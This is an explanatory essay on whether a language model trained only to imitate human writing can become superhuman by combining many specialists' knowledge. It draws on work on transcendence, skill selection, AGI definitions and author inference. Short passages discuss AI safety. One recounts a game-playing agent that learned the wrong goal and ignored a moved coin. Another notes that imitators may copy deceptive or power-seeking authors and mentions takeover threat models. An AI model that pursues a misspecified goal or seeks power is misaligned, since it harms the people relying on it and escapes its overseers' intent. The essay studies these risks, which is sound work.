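# Can a Model That Imitates Every Specialist Become Superhuman by Breadth Alone?

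## What is imitation training, and why might it set a ceiling?

Imitation training teaches an AI program to predict what people would write or do in a given situation, without rewarding it for how things turn out. It is the first stage in making a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training text comes from people in nearly every line of work and includes legal briefs, chemistry papers, repair manuals, novels and arguments in the comments under news stories. If the training works about as well as anyone could expect, the model handles a legal question as a competent lawyer would and a chemistry question as a competent chemist would, but it does nothing in either field that a professional would find remarkable. It is still unlike anyone who has ever lived, because nobody is a competent lawyer, chemist, mechanic and literary critic at once.

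In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the same odd fact, that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. They point out that such a model learns to mimic a group of people rather than any single person. Whether that makes it superhuman is disputed. The simple argument against it is that a copy should not be better than the original.

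### Predicting many authors at once

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training compares those probabilities with the token the author actually wrote. For a text of *n* tokens, the penalty that training tries to reduce, given in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) as the standard objective, amounts to

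$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true token, given everything before it. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average. *RLP* (2025) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and describes it as still the standard objective for this first stage.

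A language model turns prediction into behaviour mechanically, by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, remarks in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that people can't convert predictions into behaviour this directly. Someone who guesses what a friend is about to say is predicting sounds, but to say it herself she has to send commands to her throat, which are quite different from the sounds she predicted.

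In imitation training, a program learns to predict the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both imitator and demonstrator as rules for choosing an action given what has happened so far. Their aim is for events under the imitator to unfold much as they would have under the demonstrator. A robot that learns to fold towels from one technician has a single demonstrator, but a language model has one for every author in its training text. The text seldom labels how good each author was, so the model has to rely on context. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the result as a persona. The words in the prompt make some kinds of writer more likely than others, and the model continues the text accordingly.

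### The argument for a ceiling

Imitation training may keep a model from outdoing its demonstrators because it penalizes the model only for how poorly it predicts what people wrote. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match the writers'. Such a model makes the same mistakes as often as the writers do, and any improvement on the writers would raise its penalty.

Imagine that 70% of the people who finish the sentence "The capital of Australia is" write Canberra, and 30% write Sydney. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 is far better at geography, but its average penalty is about 1.39, so training would push it back toward the common error.

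Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a theorem. They take *k* experts and assume that each question goes to one of them at random. A perfect imitator then gives each answer with a probability equal to the plain average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Next they score answers by a measure of quality the model never sees. The expected score is also a straight average, so the imitator's score is the average of the experts' scores and cannot be higher than the best expert's. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model beats every one of its demonstrators on a test, which is therefore impossible in this setting.

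The proof assumes that the imitator answers by sampling from its unaltered probabilities, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Later in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues get past the bound by dropping the first assumption and letting the model favour its most probable answers. The second assumption matters more for breadth, because in practice lawyers write much less about chemistry than chemists do.

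People use the ceiling argument for quite different purposes. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, reports that sceptics such as Gary Marcus describe language models as next-word predictors to argue that they will keep getting better at approximating existing human knowledge but won't make another leap toward general intelligence. These sceptics find the ceiling disappointing, while some people who worry about AI would welcome it.

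### Why safety researchers want to know

Bengio and colleagues worry mostly about reinforcement learning, the other main way to train an AI system. The program tries things, a score measures the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The program can learn behaviour that no demonstrator has shown, so it isn't limited by what demonstrators can do, but nobody has vetted that behaviour either. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin had always been at the end of the level, and when the experimenters moved it, the program ignored it and went to the end anyway. That is harmless in a toy game, but a slightly wrong goal could do a great deal of damage in a system with superhuman skill and access to the real world.

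An imitator seems relatively safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about AI, agrees that imitators are not ruthless by default, since the people they imitate are not. He also thinks that a system that relies on imitation will never get far beyond the human data, and he expects developers to abandon it for that reason. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a simpler rule, that getting answers from a purely predictive model is safe only while the abilities involved stay below human level.

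A model limited to human-level skill can still behave badly. Bengio and colleagues stress that the people who wrote the training data include some who deceive and some who seek power. A system with the skills of a bad person is a familiar kind of problem that police and auditors already work on, but that reassurance is lost if the system has a set of skills that no person has.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

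Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply. A model predicting the primes from the product has to factor it, which no known method can do on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened, but a perfect predictor would have to know the results in advance.

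*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical example. Tycho Brahe spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws that govern their motion. A model trained to predict his next entry for Mars would lower its penalty by working out how planets move, whether or not Brahe could.

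This reply seriously weakens the argument's final step. When text records the world, matching it can require more understanding than its author had, so the training signal can still drive improvement beyond human level. But this doesn't establish how much actual models will improve. According to the same page, models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

A model may also repeat people's mistakes even when it knows better. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She may be much cleverer than he is, but she makes his mistakes while she is playing him. The economist Tom Cunningham gives another example in a blog post, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). A model that had learned better astronomy than the people who wrote its training text should still answer "Where will Venus be on June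 16th?" as they would. It would use the better astronomy only if the prompt were the start of an observer's record, "On June 16th Venus was observed to be". The ceiling therefore seems firmest for questions where the text holds people's opinions, and weaker where it holds measurements.

### Breadth and depth

All of this concerns depth, meaning how good a system is within one field. Breadth is the number of fields in which it is competent. The ceiling argument is most convincing when the system imitates only one person, and in that case depth and breadth hardly need separating. In Cunningham's mathematical model, a single person who writes down everything she has observed produces a program that answers every question exactly as she would. If she writes down only part of it, the program generally does worse than she does on the rest. Bengio and colleagues object to applying this to language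 models because developers train them on almost all sources of written text, so no single person's level could be the bound.

If a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist has the reverse scores, each gets 60% on a test that is half law and half chemistry. If both wrote equally often about both subjects, a perfect imitator would also get 60%, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires. If each wrote only about their own subject, the imitator would get 90% on both halves. It would beat both of them by 30 points without being better than the lawyer at law or the chemist at chemistry.

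The general point takes one line. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of person *i* in field *j*, with *m* fields. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_i s_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} s_{ij}$$

The left side is the average score of a system that matches the best demonstrator in every field, and the right side is that of the best all-round individual. They are equal only if one person is at least as good as everyone else in every field. So even a strict ceiling on depth does not put a comparable ceiling on breadth. Whether the 90% counts as "superhuman" depends on which humans set the standard, since the lawyer and the chemist could have taken the test together. The example also doesn't show whether a model can use its law and its chemistry in a single answer, because the model only has to switch between them.

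### Why today's best models are poor evidence

The strongest current systems don't settle the question, because almost none of them are trained by imitation alone. Developers first train a program to imitate text, which produces what they call a base model, and then train it further. Some of this further training is still imitation. Cunningham notes that when paid writers compose example answers and the program learns to predict them, only the people being imitated have changed. Reinforcement learning, however, is not imitation. In one common form, people rate the program's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly, so the program can learn to produce answers that no rater could have written. Bengio and colleagues say that most state-of-the-art systems use some kind of reinforcement learning. If such a system does something no human has done, either imitation or reinforcement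 learning could be responsible.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is good evidence that a system that starts from human data can surpass human ability, but it provides little evidence about imitation alone. The If Anyone Builds It page cites it as direct evidence that students can exceed their masters, since it trained extensively on human games. However, AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, and it searched through possible continuations before each move.

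People disagree about how much of a modern language model's skill comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. Byrnes holds that it comes almost entirely from imitation, though he grants that this is not obvious, and cites several papers from 2025 that play down the contribution of reinforcement learning. A commenter on his essay replied that reinforcement learning's share keeps growing, so older papers may soon lose their relevance. By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay had already called the question of what a pure text predictor could do "academic". That may be fair when forecasting the next product, but it is less fair to the safety case, which is about what imitation does on its own.

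Even the label "base model" has become a less reliable sign that a model was trained only by imitation. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model reason before it predicts the next token and rewards it when the prediction is right. *RLP* adds a reward for useful reasoning during pre-training, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* rewards a model for working out the next segment of a text. These methods still train the model to predict human writing, but they reward whatever reasoning helps it do so, and no human has to demonstrate that reasoning.

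Any result offered as evidence about breadth therefore needs one of two labels, "imitation alone" or "mixed training." "Imitation alone" covers base models with no reward training, along with controlled experiments in which the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. Two examples are the chess models of Zhang and colleagues and the language models of Abreu and colleagues. The chess models learned from the written moves and results of human games on the website Lichess, with no player ratings and no reward for winning. Abreu and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. "Mixed training" covers nearly every chatbot now in public use.

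The first kind of result isolates the effect of imitation, but only at a small scale, and it shows what imitation can do in principle. A success of the second kind shows what a whole system can do, but not where the ability came from. Failures in mixed systems are also ambiguous. Cunningham suspects that training on answers from paid non-expert writers may make a model lose some of the specialist knowledge it had learned from the original text. If so, a chatbot could do worse in a narrow field than the base model it was built from.

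## Which humans must a model beat to count as superhuman?

Calling a model superhuman means little without saying which people it must beat. In the example of the lawyer and the chemist, the model scored 90% while each of them scored 60% alone, but the two could have matched the model by dividing up the questions.

### Four ways to compare a model with a crowd

Cunningham distinguishes four standards. For each question *q*, the correct answer is $a(q)$, which he treats as a number. The model's answer is $\bar a(q)$, and the answer of person *i*, one of *n* people, is $\hat a_i(q)$. Error is the squared difference between an answer and the correct one, averaged over all the questions of interest, and *E* denotes that average. A model meets a standard if its error, $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, is no larger than the human error listed for that standard in the table.

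| Cunningham's name | Human error to match or beat | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | The error of everyone's averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

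The strong and super-strong standards differ only in where the minimum sits. Under the strong standard, one person has to answer the whole test. Under the super-strong standard, a new person can step in for every question, and it is always whoever happens to be closest to the truth. (Cunningham's own formula takes the minimum before squaring, which would favour large negative errors, but his label, "error of best human by question", makes the intention clear.)

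Despite their names, the standards don't always get harder from weak to super-strong. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and two people say 90 and 110. Each has a squared error of 100, so that is the error to beat under the weak, strong and super-strong standards. Their average is exactly right, so under the medium standard the model has to be perfect. If they say 100 and 120 instead, the average is off by 10 but the better guess is exactly right, so the strong standard is harder than the medium one. Cunningham points out that the medium and strong standards can't be ranked. The first pair of guesses shows that even the super-strong standard is sometimes easier than the medium one. The weak standard is never harder than any of the others.

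Cunningham thinks a model that imitates people can easily meet the first three standards, because it can cancel out their random errors and draw on the expertise of several people. He finds the super-strong standard the most interesting, because meeting it would take something more, such as filling gaps between what different people know.

For some tasks, no model could beat the super-strong standard. A sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so nobody can understand it better than all of its readers. In content moderation, Cunningham notes, the "correct" decision is usually a majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgement of a senior employee. A model can match that decision more often than individual raters do, but it can't improve on it. Image recognition tests have a related flaw. People usually write the answer key, so a model would lose a mark for spotting a dog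 that the labellers had missed.

### What transcendence measures

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) > \max_i R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained model, $f_i$ is expert *i*, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the average reward over the test questions. The reward can be any measure of how good an answer is. If it is negative squared error, the formula becomes Cunningham's strong standard, except that he writes "no worse than" where Zhang and colleagues write "better than". Their version is more sensible because under his, a perfect copy of the best person would already be superhuman. Abreu and colleagues adopt the same definition.

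The experts in the formula are only the people who produced the training data. One of the chess models learned from players rated no higher than 1000, and it reached a rating of around 1500 when it played only its most probable moves. It transcended everyone it learned from, but it still tended to lose to level 1 of the chess program Stockfish, and nobody would call it superhuman at chess. Zhang and colleagues say that cancelling out errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

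Transcendence also depends on the mix of questions. Zhang and colleagues consider specialists who are perfect in their own field and guess at random elsewhere. They prove that a model can transcend all of them if the test covers at least two of the fields. On a test about law alone, a model that imitates the lawyer can only tie with her. If three quarters of the questions were about law, the lawyer in the example would score 75%, and the model's lead over her would shrink from 30 points to 15.

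Adding fields, by contrast, widens the model's lead. Suppose a test covers ten fields equally, and each field has one specialist who scores 90% in it and 30% in the others. Every specialist then scores 36% overall, while a model that always answers as the right specialist still scores 90%. Its lead has grown to 54 points, though it is no better in any field than before.

### The pooled team

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways for a group to outdo its members. The members can vote, pass each question to whoever knows the subject, or reason together, as a cryptographer and a lawyer might to work out whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. Voting roughly matches Cunningham's medium standard, but none of his standards covers reasoning together, because even under the super-strong one each answer comes from one person working alone.

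A fifth standard is the pooled team, meaning all the relevant specialists working together with time to talk. If $\hat a_T(q)$ is the answer they agree on, the error to beat is $E[(a-\hat a_T)^2]$. Measuring this error requires having the specialists answer together, because it can't be calculated from their separate answers. The result will depend on how long they have, what they can look up and how well they get on.

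In *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the research organisation Epoch AI tested about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They worked in eight teams, each with four and a half hours and internet access. The AI model o4-mini-medium scored 22%, which was better than the average team but below the share of problems that at least one team solved. That model is long out of date, but its result shows that whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on the human standard chosen. Neither standard measured how the eight teams would have done working together.

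### The lawyer and the chemist again

On a question with a right and a wrong answer, the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cunningham's average error is then the share of wrong answers, so comparing scores is simpler. Answers such as "legal" and "illegal" can't be averaged, but a vote can replace the average, with a coin toss when the two experts disagree.

On a law question, the lawyer is wrong 10% of the time and the chemist 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 7% of the time, so at least one is right 93% of the time. The same holds for chemistry with the roles reversed. Someone who could always pick the better of the two answers would score 93%, slightly more than the model's 90%.

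Now suppose each question needs one legal fact and one chemical fact, such as whether a factory broke the law by releasing a certain by-product. Assume that an answer is right only if both facts are, and that errors are independent. Either expert alone gets 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of questions right. The chance that at least one of them gets the whole question right is about 47%. A model that takes the law from the lawyer and the chemistry from the chemist, and combines them without error, gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The two experts also get 81% if they talk and each trusts the other on the other's subject.

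| Who answers | One-subject questions | Two-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 27% |
| Vote, with a coin toss for ties | 60% | 27% |
| Best single person | 60% | 27% |
| Best person on each question | 93% | 47% |
| Pooled team | 90% | 81% |
| Model with both experts' knowledge | 90% | 81% |

Whether the model counts as superhuman depends on the standard and can also depend on the type of question. At best, it ties with the team. On one-subject questions, it beats the best single person but falls short of the super-strong standard. On two-fact questions, it passes the super-strong standard by 34 points, but two people could do as well by talking to each other.

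The super-strong standard can also count lucky guesses. The 93% includes the 3% of law questions that the lawyer gets wrong and the chemist gets right. If the chemist was guessing, nobody could have known to trust him on those questions without already knowing the answer. A larger crowd makes this worse. With the ten specialists from before, at least one person is right on 99.6% of the questions, and the 9.6 points above 90% come from people answering outside their own field. A model that scores 90% on that test is 54 points above the best single person, level with a team that defers to the specialist on each question, and almost 10 points below the super-strong standard.

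The team's scores depend on assumptions too. If the two experts always recognised a correct fact when either offered it, they would get 93% on the one-subject questions and 86% on the two-fact ones. If the chemist kept overruling the lawyer on law, they would do worse. The model's 81% also depends on it joining the two facts perfectly, which real models may not do.

### Definitions that grade breadth separately

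Researchers who define very capable AI often avoid this confusion by grading depth and breadth separately. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose a scale called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence). For depth, a system is Competent at a task if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert at the 90th percentile, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. For breadth, it is either narrow or general. They class AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that is both superhuman and general. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise its rating.

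Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its written English against people who are fluent and literate in English, and presumably its legal work against lawyers. A model that matched the median lawyer, the median chemist and the median practitioner in every other field would be a Competent AGI, provided it could also learn new skills, which they expect of a general system. It would stay at that level no matter how many more fields it learned to the same standard.

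Comparing a model only with people who have the relevant skill is a good way to stop breadth from being mistaken for depth, but when a task needs two fields, it isn't clear who those people are. If lawyers and chemists both count, a model that gets 81% on the two-fact questions outperforms all of them and is superhuman at that task. If only people trained in both subjects count, the model may be no better than competent, and there may be too few such people to work out a percentile. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong on the test or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high.

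According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This finer scale matters for imitators because a model competent in thirty fields and one competent in three thousand could both count as "general" on the two-way split.

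In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also from Google DeepMind, propose instead comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The comparison would cover ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Few people in the sample would be lawyers or chemists, so a broad imitator would do much better against them on knowledge questions than against specialists. It might still do badly on attention or learning. They say a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. They also mention a stronger test, in which the system has to match the highest human score on every faculty. Those ten scores could come from ten different people, so there may be no single person who has them all. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

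*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency. An adult who knows one profession well and has a reasonable general education is a much lower bar for breadth than a group of specialists in different fields.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a far higher bar in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He requires a superintelligence to far outperform the best humans in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A model that only matched the best specialist in every field would not qualify, despite its breadth, because it wouldn't be ahead in any of them.

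Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system, according to his definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. If companies and whole academic fields count as cognitive systems, a model that outdid one lawyer and one chemist would fall far short of this standard. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book's chapter about these kinds, adds that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that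 people can't do in practice, without necessarily being better at the tasks they can do.

A broad imitator doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It holds a crowd's knowledge, but it is a single system and has no colleagues to consult. According to the reading-group notes, groups often think more productively because their members know different things, but this may not be a strength of groups in general, since one fast system could also take varied approaches at different times. If the model answers a two-fact question in seconds and the lawyer and chemist need an afternoon, it is faster at equal accuracy. Whether it also does something people can't depends on whether they have to work alone. The lawyer and the chemist each fail 73% of those questions alone, but together they get 81% of them right.

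## How can one model answer like a specialist in every field?

A model can answer legal questions like a lawyer and chemistry questions like a chemist because lawyers and chemists write most of the text about their fields. Nobody has to tell it who the experts are. If the prompt asks whether a contract is enforceable, most of the similar training pages came from people who know contract law, so the most likely next words are the ones a lawyer would write. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection", or "selection" for short. Cunningham expects such a model to discuss water like a hydrologist and bugs like an entomologist. It predicts what the people who tend to answer a question would say, and they usually know more about it than the average person.

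### Who writes about what

The ceiling theorem in the first section gave every expert the same weight on every question. Abreu and colleagues let the weights vary. They write $g(i \mid x)$ for the probability that a text containing question *x* came from expert *i*, so a perfect imitator's answers follow

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the lawyer writes 95% of the legal text and the chemist writes the other 5%. She answers 90% of legal questions correctly and he answers 30%, so a model that samples from this mixture answers 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%, of them correctly. If the roles are reversed in chemistry, the model also scores 87% there, and therefore 87% on the whole test. If each expert writes half of the text in both fields, the model scores 60%, the same as either expert alone.

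For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.1 that the model can beat both only if

$$E_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert *a*'s expected reward on question *x*, and the average is over the test questions. Roughly, experts who are better on a question must also be more likely to have written about it.

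The model differs from expert *a* only when it answers as *b*, so it beats *a* only if the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$ is positive. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the condition for beating *b*, and adding the two conditions proves the theorem.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three quarters of the test is about law, and each expert writes 60% of the text in their own field. The expression above comes to 0.12, so the condition holds, but the model scores 66% and the lawyer 75%. The model would beat her on that test only if each expert wrote more than 75% of the text in their own field.

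Like the ceiling theorem, this one assumes that the model samples its answers from the probabilities it learned, without altering them. If the model instead always gives its most probable answer, and the lawyer always answers a given question the same way, the model matches her 90% as long as she writes more than half of the legal text. A modest tendency for people to write about what they know can then be enough for the model to match a specialist.

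### An experiment with 5,000 fields

Abreu and colleagues tested selection using facts about a fictional world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had another language model replace the real people and places with fictional ones, so the resulting facts couldn't have been in GPT-2's original training data. They then divided the network into 5,000 clusters of related facts, which served as possible areas of expertise.

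Each simulated expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, depending on the run, and had a false belief in place of every other fact. A false belief swapped in something of the same type, such as the wrong country for a country, so a false sentence looked just like a true one. The experts wrote paragraphs about people and places in the network, and a parameter called α controlled how closely they kept to their own fields. An expert who was right about a share *s* of the facts in a cluster wrote down any given fact from it with probability

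$$p = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

When α was 1, experts wrote nothing about clusters where they knew no facts. When α was 0.8, they wrote down a fifth of the facts they came across in those clusters and got every one wrong.

The researchers trained GPT-2 for ten passes over a million such paragraphs, then asked it to complete sentences stating the true facts. With enough experts, its accuracy was close to perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the network. Accuracy also rose steadily as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

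Experts who each know very little have to be quite disciplined about sticking to what they know. Suppose each expert knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest. At an α of 0.8, false statements about a typical fact outnumber true ones by about twenty to one. The true answer could still be the most common one, but only if the false answers differed from each other.

The experiment is good evidence that a model trained only by imitation can gather knowledge scattered across many people. It is weaker evidence about how well a model recognises a field from the wording of a question, because the test sentences followed the same simple pattern as the training text. Each test sentence also stood alone, so the model never had to answer a chemistry question after several pages of law.

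### Averaging is a different effect

The chess model learned from players rated up to 1000 but reached a rating of about 1500, because averaging cancels out the independent errors of people who attempt the same question. Weak players often find good moves but blunder in different ways, so the good move can be the most common choice even if no single player finds it reliably.

To use this, Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's temperature, which makes it favour its most probable moves more strongly. At the normal temperature, the model did not beat its demonstrators. With the temperature close to zero, its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average over the positions it faced, and by more than 5 points in some. Most of the benefit came from playing much better in a few positions.

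A second model, trained on players rated up to 1300, also reached about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that players rated 1500 don't differ from players rated 2000 in this way. They also found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which fits this explanation.

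Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the network and made independent errors, the model's most probable answers were right more than 80% of the time.

Averaging can therefore add depth by making the model better than everyone it learned from within a single field. Selection adds breadth, but it can at most match the best specialist in each field. In practice the two overlap. If a thousand lawyers each get a different 10% of legal questions wrong, their most common answer could be right far more than 90% of the time. But if the public shares a misconception about the law, a majority vote repeats it, so the model has to give more weight to lawyers.

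### Where selection fails

Selection works badly in fields where the least knowledgeable people write the most. Cunningham suspects that this is true of conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. People who doubt astrology seldom write about the personality of Virgos, and when he asked GPT-4 about it in October 2023, the model listed traits as if they were facts. In the example of the lawyer and the chemist, if the lawyer wrote only 5% of the legal text, the model would answer 33% of legal questions correctly, well below the two people's average of 60%.

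The same happens, less severely, when specialists write outside their own fields. In Cunningham's mathematical model, two people who record only what they have observed give the program more knowledge than either has. If both also write down guesses about everything else, he conjectures that the program learns the average of their beliefs, and so does worse than each person on the questions that person studied.

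Errors that everyone shares are even harder to correct. If lawyers themselves hold a mistaken view, neither averaging nor selection will fix it, because the right answer is missing from the training text or very rare in it.

TruthfulQA, a test by Lin and colleagues, consists of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reports that, with an ordinary prompt, all the models Lin and colleagues tested gave mostly wrong answers, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work found truthfulness improves again beyond a certain size. Even so, the early trend shows that better prediction of human text can make answers worse.

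### Skill that nobody wrote down

Some specialist knowledge is missing from the training text. Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, treats a chatbot as an easy way to find answers that someone has already published. He predicts that programmers will use chatbots a lot when working in Python, which has plenty of public discussion, and much less when working on a company's private software. He expects architects and manual workers, whose problems aren't mainly text, to use them little. These are conjectures about who will find chatbots useful, and he doesn't measure how accurate the chatbots are. Still, they suggest that a model could seem like a specialist in every field and yet be a poor substitute for one in many jobs.

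Tacit knowledge is skill that people use without being able to explain it. A plumber may know by feel when a joint is tight enough, but she can't convey that feel to a reader in writing. In his earlier essay, Cunningham says most human knowledge is tacit.

Tacit skill isn't always lost, though. Radiologists may not be able to say exactly how they recognise a tumour, but they can label thousands of scans. Cunningham imagines a model trained on labels from several radiologists, including one who specialises in children and one who specialises in animals. It could outperform each of them over the full range of scans without anyone explaining how to read one. The chess models similarly learned from moves, without explanations. An imitator needs a record of people's judgements or actions, and the text contains very little of either for much manual and face-to-face work.

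### The author problem

All of this treats each question separately, but real text usually comes in longer documents, and most documents have an author. A model that predicts the next word as well as possible should use the earlier words to work out who is writing, then reproduce that person's ignorance as well as her knowledge.

Suppose a page contains one person's answers to a series of questions, and the lawyer and the chemist are at first equally likely to be the author. The lawyer is three times as likely as the chemist to answer a legal question correctly, so each correct legal answer triples the odds that she is the author. The table shows how this affects a perfect predictor when it next samples an answer to a chemistry question.

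| Right legal answers so far | Chance that the lawyer is writing | Chance of a right answer on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 45% |
| 2 | 90% | 36% |
| 3 | 96% | 32% |

As the model gets better at recognizing that the lawyer is the writer, it answers chemistry questions less accurately. On the two-fact questions about factories and by-products, a perfect predictor of a page signed by the lawyer would be right 27% of the time, as she would be. It would not reach the 81% that requires both experts' knowledge, even if it had learned all the facts.

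Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, built a small example to test whether models identify authors. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author and came without a label for the author's kind. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten statements.

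A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state after the fifth word or symbol of an article. The articles the model generated also kept to a point of view. About a third fitted the first kind of author, a third the second, and the rest only the third kind. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the model had learned to continue each article consistently.

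Models trained on real text show similar results for some traits. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit inside the model indicated whether a review was favourable, and it matched the ratings, simplified to good or bad, 92% of the time. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

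A model can also infer how skilled someone is. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studies a model trained only to predict the text of chess games. A classifier reading the model's internal state could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than one reading an untrained model. The estimate of skill also affected which move the model chose. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses direct interventions and similar classifiers to study how Maia-2, a newer model trained on human chess games, simulates players of different strengths.

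Averaging can remove random mistakes even when a model is imitating only one player, so the chess result is possible even if the model can tell that a weak player is moving. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outdo a single expert whose mistakes are random, as long as it favours its most probable answers. Averaging would not make up for the lawyer's ignorance of chemistry if she would give the same wrong answer every time.

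### Where breadth within one conversation comes from

Chatbots discuss law and chemistry in the same conversation, so something must offset the pull toward a single author. Text with several authors may do so, such as a textbook with chapters by ten specialists or a question-and-answer site where a lawyer answers one post and a chemist the next. When a prompt resembles such text, the best prediction after a legal passage can be a passage by a chemist.

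Something similar can happen in stories, because the narrator may know more than the characters. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 the start of a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added in the story that this was wrong and explained why.

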